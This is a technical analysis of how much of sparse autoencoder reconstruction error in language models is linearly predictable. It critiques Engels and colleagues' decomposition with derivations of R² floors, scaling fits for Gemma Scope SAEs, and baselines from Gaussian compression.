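Such errors would also break an assumption that Engels and colleagues make when they interpret the split, that a linear map cannot predict any of the introduced error. They consider this reasonable because the SAE is a nonlinear function of x, but acknowledge that if any of it were linearly predictable, they would underestimate introduced error and overestimate the dense component. A latent that is consistently too weak could plausibly cause this.

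### Averaging over coordinates

The reported R² values have a separate problem, which would remain even if everyone agreed on what the linear part contains. They are averages over coordinates, which, as Shi and colleagues caution, may differ from the share of total variance explained. For the total, each coordinate's R² must count in proportion to its variance vⱼ:

total R² = Σ vⱼRⱼ² / Σ vⱼ

The average and the total agree if all coordinates have the same variance, or if the high-variance coordinates are no easier or harder to predict than the rest. Otherwise they can differ almost without limit. Take an error with two coordinates, one with a variance of 99 and the other with a variance of 1:

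| R² of the first coordinate | R² of the second coordinate | Average R² | Total R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

An average of 0.5 is therefore compatible with a linear map that explains almost none of the error or almost all of it.

The average R² also depends on the choice of axes. If the two coordinates in the first row of the table are uncorrelated, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates that mix the old ones equally. Each has a variance of 50, of which the regression explains 0.5. The average R² falls from 0.5 to 0.01, although the error and prediction vectors have not changed. The total R² stays at 0.01.

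Total R² has a further advantage, which is that it connects the two kinds of FVU. The variance of the nonlinear part is the variance of the error times the unexplained share, 1 − R². Dividing by the variance of the activation gives

nonlinear FVU = FVU × (1 − total R²)

If an SAE has an FVU of 0.30 and its error resembles the one in the first row of the table, the nonlinear FVU is 0.297. Using the average R² in the formula would give 0.15 instead.

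For the SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 near 60, Engels and colleagues report that the linear and nonlinear parts are about equal in both length and the R² they account for. Equal lengths imply a total R² of roughly 0.5, so for this SAE "about half" seems to describe the total variance fairly too. The two measures could still differ for others of the 329 SAEs.

Weighting by variance can itself be misleading when a single direction accounts for most of the variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that one direction holds 70% to 99.9% of the activation's variance in the middle layers of ten models. A few extremely large activation values cause this. SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, which lowers the FVU even if they reconstruct other directions badly. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of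 the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

This affects FVU and nonlinear FVU much more than it affects the R² of the error. Error along the dominant direction makes up less than 0.3% of the total error in these SAEs, so it has almost no effect on the total R². Both FVUs divide by the variance of the activation, so the dominant direction shrinks them by the same factor. In Gemma 2 9B, that direction holds 70% of the variance, so measuring FVU only outside it would give values about 3.3 times as high.

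That figure includes the first token of each text, where the largest activations often occur. Leaving out the first token reduces the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens, so this effect probably doesn't distort their FVUs for Llama, but it may distort those for the Gemma models.

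## How the predictable share changes with width and sparsity

The linearly predictable part makes up most of the error in some SAEs and a small fraction in others, depending on dictionary width and L0. This trend matters when deciding whether to train larger SAEs, since more compute will reduce only the error that keeps shrinking as dictionaries grow, and any part that doesn't shrink needs a different remedy.

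### Trends with width and L0

Engels and colleagues repeated both regressions on Gemma Scope SAEs of many widths and sparsities. The results moved in these directions:

| Quantity | As width rises at a fixed L0 | As L0 rises at a fixed width |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the squared length of the error | falls | mostly rises |
| R² for the error vector | falls | falls |
| Nonlinear FVU | roughly constant in the middle layers, falls somewhat in the others tested | falls |

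Since FVU equals nonlinear FVU divided by 1 − R², we can also infer how the linear part changes from the last two rows. In the middle layers, a wider SAE has a smaller error, and nearly all of the reduction is in the linear part. A higher L0 shrinks both parts, but it must shrink the linear part faster, because the R² for the vector falls.

Some of the trend with L0 would appear regardless of what the activations contained. An SAE with an L0 of zero has a constant output, which gives an R² of 1 and a nonlinear FVU of 0. As latents become active, R² can only fall from 1 and nonlinear FVU can only rise from 0. The Gemma Scope SAEs must have L0s above the point where nonlinear FVU peaks, because their nonlinear FVU falls as L0 rises.

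### Which layers have a constant nonlinear part

Nonlinear FVU stayed constant as width increased at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Engels and colleagues also tested layers 5 and 19 of the smaller model and layers 9 and 31 of the larger one. At these additional layers, the two R² values behaved much the same, but nonlinear FVU fell somewhat as width increased.

The published paper is inconsistent on this last point. Its main text describes a slight decrease at these layers "as L0 increases", while the appendix and the captions of the relevant plots describe a decrease with width. The captions are almost certainly right, because the main text then contrasts this decrease with one that occurs as L0 rises, which makes sense only if the first decrease was with width.

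There is little evidence for a decrease at these layers, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) lists seven Gemma Scope widths at layer 20 of the 9B model but only three at layers 9 and 31. The plots are heat maps, and most of their coloured area is linear interpolation between actual SAEs.

The middle layers may also be atypical. Zaher and colleagues used 844 SAEs to measure how fast reconstruction error falls with width at every layer of both Gemma 2 models. Error falls quickly with width in the first layers. The rate then drops to a low point in the middle of the model and rises to a second peak about five-sixths of the way through. Extra width therefore reduces total error comparatively little in the middle layers, which Engels and colleagues focused on. A nonlinear part that looks constant there might shrink visibly elsewhere,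 and there is some evidence of this in the four other layers.

### The fit for Gemma 2 9B

For the layer-20 SAEs with an L0 closest to 60, Engels and colleagues fitted a power law plus a constant, the form that Gao and colleagues had used for GPT-4:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317)

They fitted a horizontal line to the nonlinear FVU of the same SAEs, at 0.122.

Only the second term of the curve depends on width. Doubling the number of latents cuts this term by about 20%, and halving the term takes roughly nine times as many latents. The linear part of the error is the gap between the curve and the horizontal line. With 16,000 latents, the curve is at 0.311 and the gap is 0.189, so the linear part makes up 61% of the error.

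This doesn't quite agree with the paper's description of the 16,000-latent SAE used in several later experiments, which says the linear and nonlinear parts of its error are about equal. Equal parts would put its nonlinear FVU at about 0.155, half of 0.311. The table gives the linear share for both values, assuming that nonlinear FVU is the same at every width. These shares are calculated from the fitted curve, not measured.

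| Width | FVU from the fit | Linear share if nonlinear FVU is 0.122 | Linear share if nonlinear FVU is 0.155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.31 | 61% | 50% |
| 131,000 | 0.25 | 51% | 38% |
| 1 million | 0.22 | 44% | 29% |
| limit of the fit | 0.186 | 34% | 17% |

The disagreement may only be loose wording. If the variance splits 61 to 39, the linear part is about 25% longer than the nonlinear part, which is arguably "approximately equal". Alternatively, the nonlinear FVU at 16,000 latents might be near 0.155. It would then be more than a quarter above the fitted line, some wider SAEs would have to be below the line, and the nonlinear part would shrink with width after all. Or the plotted FVUs may be averages over coordinates, like the paper's other vector results, in which case their ratio need not equal a share of total variance.

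Under either value, the linear share drops by 16 to 21 percentage points between 16,000 and 1 million latents.

Engels and colleagues further divide the linear part in two. They attribute the term that shrinks with width to absent features, which a wider SAE would learn. The remaining 0.186 − 0.122 = 0.064 is linear error that, if the fits hold, would persist at any width. On these figures, extra width could eventually remove 40% of the error of an SAE with 16,000 latents, but only 15% for one with a million. Bringing FVU to within 0.01 of the constant would take about 47 million latents.

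### The same tokens stay hard

The curve describes averages over tokens. A wider SAE could reach a lower average by fixing the worst tokens, or by improving all of them a little. To find out which, Engels and colleagues took pairs of layer-20 SAEs with an L0 near 60 and predicted the squared error length of the wider one from that of the narrower one:

‖e₂‖² ≈ c‖e₁‖²

The same multiplier c applies to every token, so the prediction can succeed only if the two SAEs do badly on the same tokens. It does succeed, with a high R² for every pair, though R² declines as the two widths get further apart. From the fitted curve, c should be roughly 0.7 for the pair furthest apart in width, 16,000 and 1 million latents.

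Researchers can tell which tokens a large SAE will reconstruct worst without training it. They would need to train it to estimate c, but c doesn't affect how the tokens rank.

Engels and colleagues explain the result by supposing that the dense component and the introduced error stay mostly constant as width grows, so that a large SAE's error is a slightly smaller version of a small one's. The high R² is consistent with this account but doesn't favour it over others. For example, if each doubling of width cut every token's squared error by 10%, a single multiplier would predict the wider SAE's errors perfectly from the narrower one's, but the error would keep shrinking towards zero.

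A constant average can hide large changes on individual tokens that cancel out, so splitting the error on each token is more informative. Engels and colleagues plotted the lengths of the linear and nonlinear parts for a sample of 100 tokens at all seven widths. The linear part shrank as width grew, while the nonlinear part mostly kept its length on each token.

If that pattern holds generally, one multiplier can't be the best predictor. Suppose widening an SAE halves the squared length of the linear part and leaves the nonlinear part alone. Two tokens with the same total error can then improve by very different amounts (the table ignores the dot product between the two parts, which averages to zero):

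| Token | Linear part, narrow SAE | Nonlinear part, narrow SAE | Total, narrow SAE | Total, wide SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 10 | 9 |

A single multiplier must predict the same total for both tokens. Adding the squared length of the nonlinear part as a second input fixes this. If the linear part shrinks to a fraction s of its squared length, then

‖e₂‖² = s‖e₁‖² + (1 − s)‖n₁‖²

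With s = 0.5, this gives 5 + 1 = 6 for token A and 5 + 4 = 9 for token B.

Engels and colleagues tried this second input on the real SAEs. It reduced the unexplained variance in the wider SAE's squared error length by up to 5% in relative terms, so an R² of 0.90 would rise to at most 0.905. They call the improvement small but noticeable and take it as evidence that the nonlinear part contains more introduced error than the linear part. But the formula requires only that the nonlinear part persist, whatever it consists of.

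The small gain has at least two possible explanations. The error may split into linear and nonlinear parts in similar proportions on most tokens, so the second input would add little. Or the nonlinear part may vary more from width to width than it did on the 100 plotted tokens.

### How far the curve can be trusted

Engels and colleagues expect the nonlinear FVU at layer 20 to stay constant beyond a million latents because it has been constant over several widths. This expectation is linked to the constant in the curve because nonlinear FVU can never exceed FVU. Nonlinear FVU can therefore stay at 0.122 at all larger widths only if FVU never falls below 0.122.

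The evidence that FVU levels off is a slight bend in the curve. A pure power law through the curve's values at 16,000 and 131,000 latents predicts an FVU of 0.202 at a million latents, which is 0.017 below the 0.219 given by the curve with a constant. If the pure power law were right, FVU would fall below 0.122 at about 140 million latents, and the nonlinear part would have to shrink from then on. It must shrink eventually in any case, because a dense enough dictionary leaves almost no error of either kind.

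A bend of this size could have other causes. The SAEs closest to an L0 of 60 differ in L0. In other experiments, Engels and colleagues used layer-20 SAEs with an L0 of about 68 at 16,000 latents and 62 at 131,000. The extra active latents lower the narrow SAE's error, which makes width look less useful than it is. Zaher and colleagues avoid this problem by interpolating between SAEs to compare widths at the same L0. They also point out that Gemma Scope's training budgets vary with width, so even their fits describe these SAEs rather than fully trained ones.

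The constant also depends on how the SAE chooses its latents. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which keeps the dictionary but searches for a better set of active latents on each token. The new fits were

FVU = 0.136 + 2.342 × width^(−0.272)

with the nonlinear part at 0.117. Between 16,000 and 1 million latents, the old and new curves differ by at most 0.03. Their constants differ by 0.05, and the limiting linear share drops from 34% to 14%. Neither the model nor the dictionaries changed, so 0.186 can't be a property of the activations alone. The claim that some linear error survives at any width is weaker still, as it rests on the difference between two extrapolated numbers, and that difference shrank from 0.064 to 0.019.

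At most layers, Gemma Scope SAEs can't show whether a constant exists. Zaher and colleagues note that only two widths are common to every layer, and a pure power law fits any two points perfectly. They could fit a constant at only six layers, three in each model, and they first discarded widths at which the error rose or the trend looked implausible. Discarding widths this way is a defensible way to handle noisy data, but it favours smooth curves.

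When a curve has a constant term, fitting a power law without one underestimates the exponent. The layer 20 curve, for example, has an exponent of 0.317, but a pure power law through its values at 16,000 and 131,000 latents has an exponent of only about 0.10. A layer that seems to improve slowly with width may therefore have a small exponent or a large constant, and measurements at two widths can't distinguish these cases.

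### Features that take many latents

The label "absent features" is accurate only if wider SAEs improve by learning new features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes how the error can fall while the SAE learns few new features. A feature manifold is a feature with more than one dimension whose values form a curve or surface, such as a circle for a concept that repeats in a cycle. An SAE can cover this shape with many latents, each active on a small part of it. Adding latents makes the covering finer and lowers the loss slightly.

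Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of dividing N latents among features. The i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents is n^−β.

- If α is smaller than β, the total loss falls as N^−α, and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N.
- If β is smaller than α, the total loss falls as N^−β, and the number of features grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

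In one simulation of the second case, a single common manifold took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

You can't tell from the loss curve which case applies, since both produce a power law. At layer 20, for example, the exponent is 0.317. If this is α, an SAE with 1 million latents finds 64 times as many features as one with 16,000. If it is β and α is 1, it finds only about 15 times as many. Michaud and colleagues don't know which case real SAEs are in. They found that SAEs stop adding latents to a manifold early when its points also vary in distance from the origin, as they would if the feature varied in strength, so the problem may not arise in practice.

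The split into linear and nonlinear parts offers a clue. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle and a TopK SAE keeps one latent per token, with its latents pointing in evenly spaced directions. With four latents, this is the dictionary from the first toy example. Symmetry makes the best linear prediction of the error a multiple of x, and the fractions of variance can then be calculated exactly:

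| Latents on the circle | FVU | Nonlinear FVU |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 0.149 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

Covering the circle more finely mainly reduces the nonlinear part of the error. At layer 20, however, the linear part shrank while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. This is some evidence that the SAEs at that layer did not improve mainly by covering simple curves more finely, unless newly learned features added as much nonlinear error as the finer covering removed.

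Manifolds with more dimensions are harder to rule out because covering them takes far more latents. Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 synthetic manifolds with between 4 and 16 dimensions, varying curvature separately. They used five widths, from 256 to 4,096 latents, and kept k at 32. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature mattered more for the error left at the largest width, explaining 51% of the variation, against 23% for dimension. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly.

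Among the six Gemma layers with enough widths to fit a constant, those with higher curvature and dimension had a higher constant. Each model contributed only three layers, so the order within each model would match by chance one time in six. Zaher and colleagues call this evidence suggestive and leave open whether the remaining error would persist at unlimited width.

Zaher and colleagues' result suggests another possible explanation for the constant nonlinear part. A strongly curved manifold with many dimensions leaves an error that extra latents reduce very slowly. If that error resembles the circle's, a linear map can predict little of it, and it could look constant over a 64-fold range of widths. Zaher and colleagues measured only the total error, so testing this would require running the vector regression on their synthetic manifolds at each width.

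## How much predictability to expect if no feature is missing

The predictable share of the error falls as dictionaries widen, but this trend doesn't show how large the share would be for an SAE that missed no features. It would still be above zero, because the SAE error, e = x − x̂, contains the activation x itself, which makes some of the error predictable whatever the activation is made of.

Engels and colleagues describe their R² values as "much higher than we might expect" but do not calculate what to expect. The baselines below come from textbook results on least squares and data compression, not from any published study of SAEs. Unless stated otherwise, they concern the share of total variance.

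### Noise in the SAE and noise in the activation

Suppose an SAE reproduced every feature perfectly and then added random noise independent of the activation x. The error would be that noise, and its R² would be 0. A real SAE can't add independent noise because its output is a fixed function of x. Its error can at best be uncorrelated with x.

A linear map can predict some of the error if the noise is already part of the activation. Suppose x is a sum of features plus noise, and the SAE reproduces only the features. The error is again pure noise, but x now contains it. In a direction that no feature uses, the activation's component is all noise, so a linear map predicts the error there with an R² of 1. In a direction where the features have a variance of 3 and the noise has a variance of 1, the best linear prediction of the noise is a quarter of the component's deviation from its mean, which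 gives an R² of 1/4.

A linear map can therefore predict noise in unused directions as accurately as it predicts missing features, even though a linear probe can't predict the noise's squared length.

Engels and colleagues tested both kinds of noise on synthetic activations, using reconstructions from a layer-20 SAE with 16,000 latents. They passed these back through the same SAE, masking some latents to imitate missing features. They added Gaussian noise to the synthetic activations to imitate a dense component, and to the SAE's output to imitate introduced error. Then they estimated both amounts from the split into linear and nonlinear parts:

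| Correlation with | Estimated dense component | Estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the activation | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Noise added to the SAE's output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The method separates the two kinds of noise well. But the noise on the output was independent of the activation, so no linear map could have predicted it. The experiment therefore doesn't test the paper's assumption that an SAE's own errors are unpredictable.

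### A floor from least squares

For an SAE trained only to minimize squared error, the FVU sets a minimum for R², provided that the error and the reconstruction are uncorrelated overall. Uncorrelated overall here means that the dot product e·x̂ averages to zero when all vectors are measured from their means.

1. Since x = x̂ + e, the average of e·x equals the average of e·e, which is the variance of the error.
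2. Now predict the error with a single multiple of the activation, e ≈ mx. Least squares sets m to the average of e·x divided by the variance of x, which is the FVU.
3. This prediction explains a share of the error's variance equal to the FVU.
4. The full regression can choose any matrix, including this multiple, so it does at least as well.

Therefore

total R² ≥ FVU

The same bound follows from the exact formula. If the error is uncorrelated with the reconstruction in every pair of coordinates, then Cov(e, x) = Cov(e), and

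total R² = tr(Cov(e) Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(e)) / tr(Cov(e))

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that this is at least tr(Cov(e)) / tr(Cov(x)), which is the FVU.

The condition holds if the decoder is the least-squares solution for the strengths it receives. The error is then uncorrelated with each latent's strength, because otherwise adjusting that latent's direction would reduce the squared error. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of the strengths plus a constant, so the error is uncorrelated with the reconstruction too.

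The floor needs only the overall condition, which is the same as a relative reconstruction bias γ of 1. Training pushes γ towards 1. Multiplying all the encoder's scores and any JumpReLU thresholds by the same factor changes the length of the reconstruction without changing which latents fire. A fully trained SAE should therefore already have the best factor, and O'Neill and colleagues found γ close to 1 for Gemma Scope.

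At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the floors for 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents are 0.31, 0.25 and 0.22. The linear shares calculated earlier for these widths are 0.50–0.61, 0.38–0.51 and 0.29–0.44, so the floor makes up between about half and three-quarters of the linear share. The floor falls by 0.09 from the narrowest SAE to the widest, while the linear share falls by 0.16 to 0.21. So roughly half of the decline in predictability would occur even if the wider SAEs had reduced their error without learning any missing features.

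Engels and colleagues report the R² averaged over coordinates, which has a similar lower bound. With a least-squares decoder, the R² for each coordinate is at least its FVU, so the average R² is at least the average of these FVUs. The lowest R² they measured, 0.15, would be unremarkable for an SAE that leaves 15% of the variance in each coordinate unexplained.

### What an excess over the floor measures

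R² equals the floor when the SAE leaves the same fraction of variance unexplained in every direction. When the fractions differ, R² is higher. If the error and the activation have the same principal components, then

total R² = FVU + (variance of the unexplained fractions) / FVU

with each direction weighted by its activation variance. For the SAE with 16,000 latents, an R² of 0.50 to 0.61 would require the fractions to have a standard deviation of 0.24 to 0.30. For the one with a million latents, it would be 0.12 to 0.22. On these figures, wider SAEs reconstruct different directions more evenly.

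An R² at the floor doesn't show that no feature is missing. In another experiment, Engels and colleagues made synthetic activations from 100,000 random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space, with about 100 active at a time. They imitated an SAE by deleting some of the directions, so the error consisted entirely of missing features. As they varied the number of deleted directions, the share of variance that the reconstruction and the linear prediction together explained traced a parabola with its lowest point in the middle. They had expected that share to stay constant.

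They conclude that random vectors are a poor substitute for real activations. The floor could explain the shape. That many random directions cover the space fairly evenly, so deleting a fraction f of the variance leaves about the same fraction unexplained in every direction. R² is then about f, and the nonlinear FVU is about f(1 − f), a parabola that peaks when half the variance is deleted. Missing features in heavy superposition can therefore leave an error no more predictable than the floor.

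The floor also weakens one argument against uniform shrinkage, the low cosine between the predicted error and the activation. Under the same condition, the overall cosine is √(FVU / R²), or about 0.7 to 0.9 for the layer-20 SAEs, but Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5. They may have compared the prediction with x itself rather than with its deviation from the mean, or averaged the cosine over individual tokens. Either choice could lower the figure. The evidence from γ is unaffected.

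### When the condition fails

A penalty on the latents' strengths violates the condition. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) rewrites the training problem for SAEs with this penalty so that part of it applies to the dictionary's directions. The best dictionary is then a ridge regression solution, which shrinks the coefficients and so increases the error. The reconstructions are too short, so the error correlates positively with them and becomes easier to predict.

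Even a small bias changes the floor. For an SAE with an FVU of 0.31, the floor is 0.38 if γ is 0.95 and 0.24 if γ is 1.05. The SAEs that Engels and colleagues tested were trained without a penalty on strengths, although the JumpReLU loss penalizes the number of active latents.

Changing the text can also break the condition, because least squares guarantees it only on the training data. Dorrell tested a related set of optimality conditions on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, trained on English web text. None of 14 million pairs of latents violated the conditions on that text. There were also no violations on English Wikipedia, but there were some on French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and code. These conditions concern how latents relate to one another, so they give only indirect evidence about the floor. A similar test for the floor could check whether e·x̂ averages to zero on the Pile.

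The floor may also explain why the medical SAEs that O'Neill and colleagues trained have less predictable errors than Gemma Scope SAEs. The medical SAEs explain 15–20% more variance, and if that figure is in percentage points, their floor is 0.15 to 0.20 lower. Clinical text also differs from the general text used to train the Gemma Scope SAEs, so the condition may not hold for the Gemma Scope SAEs.

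### Compressing data that has no features

R² can be much higher than the floor, even for data without any sparse features. For example, Gaussian vectors with three independent coordinates, whose variances are 4, 1 and 0.25, contain nothing resembling a feature that is absent on most tokens and present on a few.

Information theory gives the best way to compress such data to a fixed number of bits, called reverse water-filling. It sets an error level, the "water level", and treats each coordinate according to its variance:

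- If the variance is above the level, the code describes the coordinate just precisely enough to bring its error variance down to the level.
- If the variance is below the level, the code spends no bits on the coordinate, and its error variance equals its whole variance.

A lower water level costs more bits. A level of 0.5 uses 2 bits per vector and gives these results:

| Coordinate's variance | Error variance | R² of the error | Predictable error variance |
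|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Total: 5.25 | 1.25 | 0.45 | 0.5625 |

In the optimal code, the error is independent of the reconstruction, so each coordinate's R² equals its error variance divided by its total variance, as in the earlier example with noise. The FVU is 1.25 / 5.25 ≈ 0.24, but a linear map predicts 0.5625 / 1.25 = 45% of the error variance.

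Nearly half of the predictable error comes from the coordinate that the code drops. Its variance is small, but as *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) points out in another context, small variance alone doesn't make a component harder to recover linearly. This coordinate could be called a missing direction, but describing it more precisely with the same 2 bits would make the other two less precise and increase the total error.

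The example also reproduces part of the trend with width. Going from 1 bit to 2 lowers the FVU from 0.43 to 0.24, while the nonlinear FVU falls only from 0.14 to 0.13. Almost all of the improvement is in the linear part, as it was in the middle layers of Gemma 2, even though the code has learned no features. The similarity is gone by 4.5 bits, where the nonlinear FVU is down to 0.06 and the R² to 0.22.

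For data with thousands of dimensions, the baseline depends on how quickly the variances decrease from the largest principal component to the smallest. The next table gives the R² for optimally compressed Gaussian data with 3,584 dimensions, the same number as in Gemma 2 9B. The variance of the i-th component is proportional to 1/√i in one case and 1/i in the other.

| FVU | Linear share calculated for Gemma 2 9B | Gaussian, variances ∝ 1/√i | Gaussian, variances ∝ 1/i |
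|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.50–0.61 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 0.38–0.51 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 0.22 | 0.29–0.44 | 0.29 | 0.74 |

Most of the R² values measured for Gemma 2 9B are higher than featureless data would produce with the slowly decreasing variances, but all of them are well below what it would produce with the faster decrease. We can't tell whether the measured R² is high or low without knowing the variances of the real activations.

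Optimal compression is also an idealization. It encodes many vectors jointly, while an SAE represents each activation separately with a few latents. An SAE could also distribute its error differently, even on Gaussian data.

Real activations seem to have structure beyond their variances. Delisle and Tan compared their SAEs with two versions of PCA, giving each method 64 coefficients. The fixed version uses the same 64 components on every token, while the adaptive one picks the 64 with the largest coefficients on each token. On Gemma 2 9B, with the direction of greatest variance excluded, fixed PCA left 52% of the variance unexplained, adaptive PCA 44% and the SAE 21%. Some of the SAE's advantage may come from having four times as many directions to choose from. The comparison measures only the amount of error, so it doesn't give a baseline for R².

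### When one direction dominates

The floor can be almost useless when a single direction accounts for most of the variance. For the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B, the floor is only 0.0004.

Almost none of the autoencoders' error lies along the dominant direction, so the right floor for R² is the FVU outside that direction, which is 0.33. Repeating the derivation with that direction removed gives this result. An R² of 0.35 is barely above this floor, though it would look like strong evidence of structure if compared with 0.0004.

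The correction is also large for several of their other SAEs, raising the floor from 0.004 to 0.14 for GPT-2, from 0.008 to 0.26 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.22 for Gemma 2 9B.

Some suites of public SAEs need less correction than others. Delisle and Tan found that leaving out the dominant direction typically raises the FVU by only 2–5% for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. An increase of that size would raise the layer-20 SAE's floor from 0.31 to at most about 0.33. The dominant direction therefore probably doesn't distort the FVUs in *Decomposing the Dark Matter* much, even though it accounts for a large share of the variance in Gemma 2 9B.

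For Gemma Scope 2, the FVU roughly doubles. For Qwen Scope, a suite for Alibaba's models, it rises almost a hundredfold, but only by about 3% if the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths are removed first. Delisle and Tan attribute part of the difference between suites to preprocessing. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the correction factor is 10.9 on the original activations and 1.03 on the normalized activations the SAE was built for.

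### Controls that would settle the comparison

An R² above that of Gaussian data with the same covariance and FVU would be evidence of a dictionary failure. In the Gaussian baseline, the fraction of variance left unexplained in a direction depends only on that direction's variance, and it is smallest in the highest-variance directions. A failure would appear as a high-variance direction that the SAE reconstructs poorly even though it reconstructs lower-variance ones well. Researchers could look for such directions by plotting the unexplained fraction along each principal component against that component's variance. A direction that stands out could still be a dense direction rather than a missing feature.

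The most direct control is to measure the covariance of the activations, draw Gaussian vectors with that covariance, train an SAE of the same width and L0 on them and run the vector regression. A version that takes less compute skips the training and calculates the R² from the measured variances of the principal components, using the water level that gives the SAE's FVU.

Neither version appears to have been published. The Gaussian control by Gao and colleagues comes closest, but as Shi and colleagues note, it matches only the dimension of the activations, not their covariance. If every direction has the same variance and the SAE treats all directions alike, the R² equals the FVU, so this control would reproduce the floor.

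Randomly initialised models provide another control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. Explained variance and automated interpretability scores were broadly similar for trained and random models. The latents differed more, as those in random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens and didn't become more abstract in later layers.

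A random model still has features because its input is text. Heap and colleagues suggest that the text may already have a superposed structure that random layers preserve. Comparing the R² for trained and random models would therefore show how much predictability comes from what the model learned, but not the R² to expect from data without features.

Another version, closer to featureless data, gives the trained model fresh Gaussian noise in place of each token's embedding. The SAEs often explained far less of the variance in this version, which raises the floor for how predictable their error is. The error could therefore be more predictable here, even though this version has the least structure.

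A control for the opposite case would use a dictionary known to be bad, such as an SAE whose decoder is frozen at its random starting directions while the rest is trained. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which these and similarly constrained SAEs score 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. A frozen decoder learns no feature directions, so comparing the R² of the SAE's error with that SAE's own floor would show what a failed dictionary looks like in this regression.

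## Whether the predictable part consists of missing features

Engels and colleagues interpret the linear part of the error as mostly features missing from the dictionary, plus a dense component, and the nonlinear part as mostly errors the SAE introduces. A high R² isn't enough to show this, because compressed Gaussian data can produce one without containing any features. They support their interpretation with a model of what activations contain and several experiments, one of which failed but was still informative.

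### A model with three terms

The model assumes that only some of what a language model represents takes the form of feature directions. An activation is then a sum of features, each with a strength wᵢ and a direction yᵢ, plus a dense component:

x = Σ wᵢyᵢ + dense(x)

The dense component could be Gaussian noise, a representation that no set of fixed directions captures, or anything else that doesn't fit into a few dimensions. Engels and colleagues assume that a sparse dictionary can't learn it. They also assume that the SAE learns the most common features and gets their strengths and directions slightly wrong. Subtracting the reconstruction from the activation leaves

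e = dense component + introduced error + missing features

The introduced error is the sum, over the learned features, of each feature's true contribution minus its reconstructed one. (The paper's displayed definition has the opposite sign, which makes no difference to its size.)

Two more assumptions connect this model to the regression: a linear map recovers all of the dense component and the missing features, and none of the introduced error. The nonlinear part is then exactly the introduced error. As the dictionary widens, missing features disappear from the linear part and the dense component stays. Applied to the curves fitted at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the model gives these shares of the activation's variance:

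| Width | Missing features | Dense component | Introduced error | Missing features as a share of the linear part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 66% |
| 131,000 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 50% |
| 1 million | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 34% |

So even if every assumption holds, "mostly missing features" describes the linear part of the narrow SAEs but not that of the widest one.

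The model also fails a consistency check. Which features are missing depends only on the dictionary, and gradient pursuit changes only how the SAE picks its active latents, so the missing-feature column should stay the same. When the curve is fitted to the gradient pursuit results, however, the column rises from 0.125 to 0.167 at 16,000 latents and from 0.033 to 0.054 at 1 million. Unless the fits are too imprecise to support the division, some of what is counted as missing features must be something else under at least one of the two encoders.

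The assumption about what a linear map recovers is exactly true only if the missing features and the dense component lie in directions perpendicular to all the learned features. A dictionary of 16,000 latents has more than four times as many directions as Gemma 2 9B has dimensions. If those directions span the space, no perpendicular direction is left. Engels and colleagues need only the weaker condition that learned features contribute little variance in the directions where missing features lie.

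Learned and missing features may differ only in degree. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives a closed-form solution for an idealized SAE and finds that the SAE reproduces features below their true strength when they share dimensions with other features. The shrinkage grows as more features share a dimension, and some features vanish altogether. In the three-term model, a feature reproduced at a tenth of its strength counts as learned, and the missing nine-tenths counts as introduced error. A linear map might predict that error about as well as the error from an entirely missing feature.

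### A test with known features

The true features of a language model are unknown. Engels and colleagues tested both kinds of noise with synthetic activations, whose true features are known. These activations are the reconstructions of an SAE with 16,000 latents, and those latents are the true features.

Each estimate closely tracked its own kind of noise, with correlations of 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for the introduced error. When latents were masked to imitate missing features, the reconstruction explained less variance and the linear prediction made up the difference. This is also what the model predicts, so in this setting the regression recovers missing features.

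These correlations show that the estimates rise and fall with the true amounts, not that they equal them. An estimate that was always half the true introduced error would have a correlation of 1 with it. Engels and colleagues note that the estimated introduced error also had a correlation of 0.14 with the noise added to the activation, so some of the dense component may end up in the nonlinear part.

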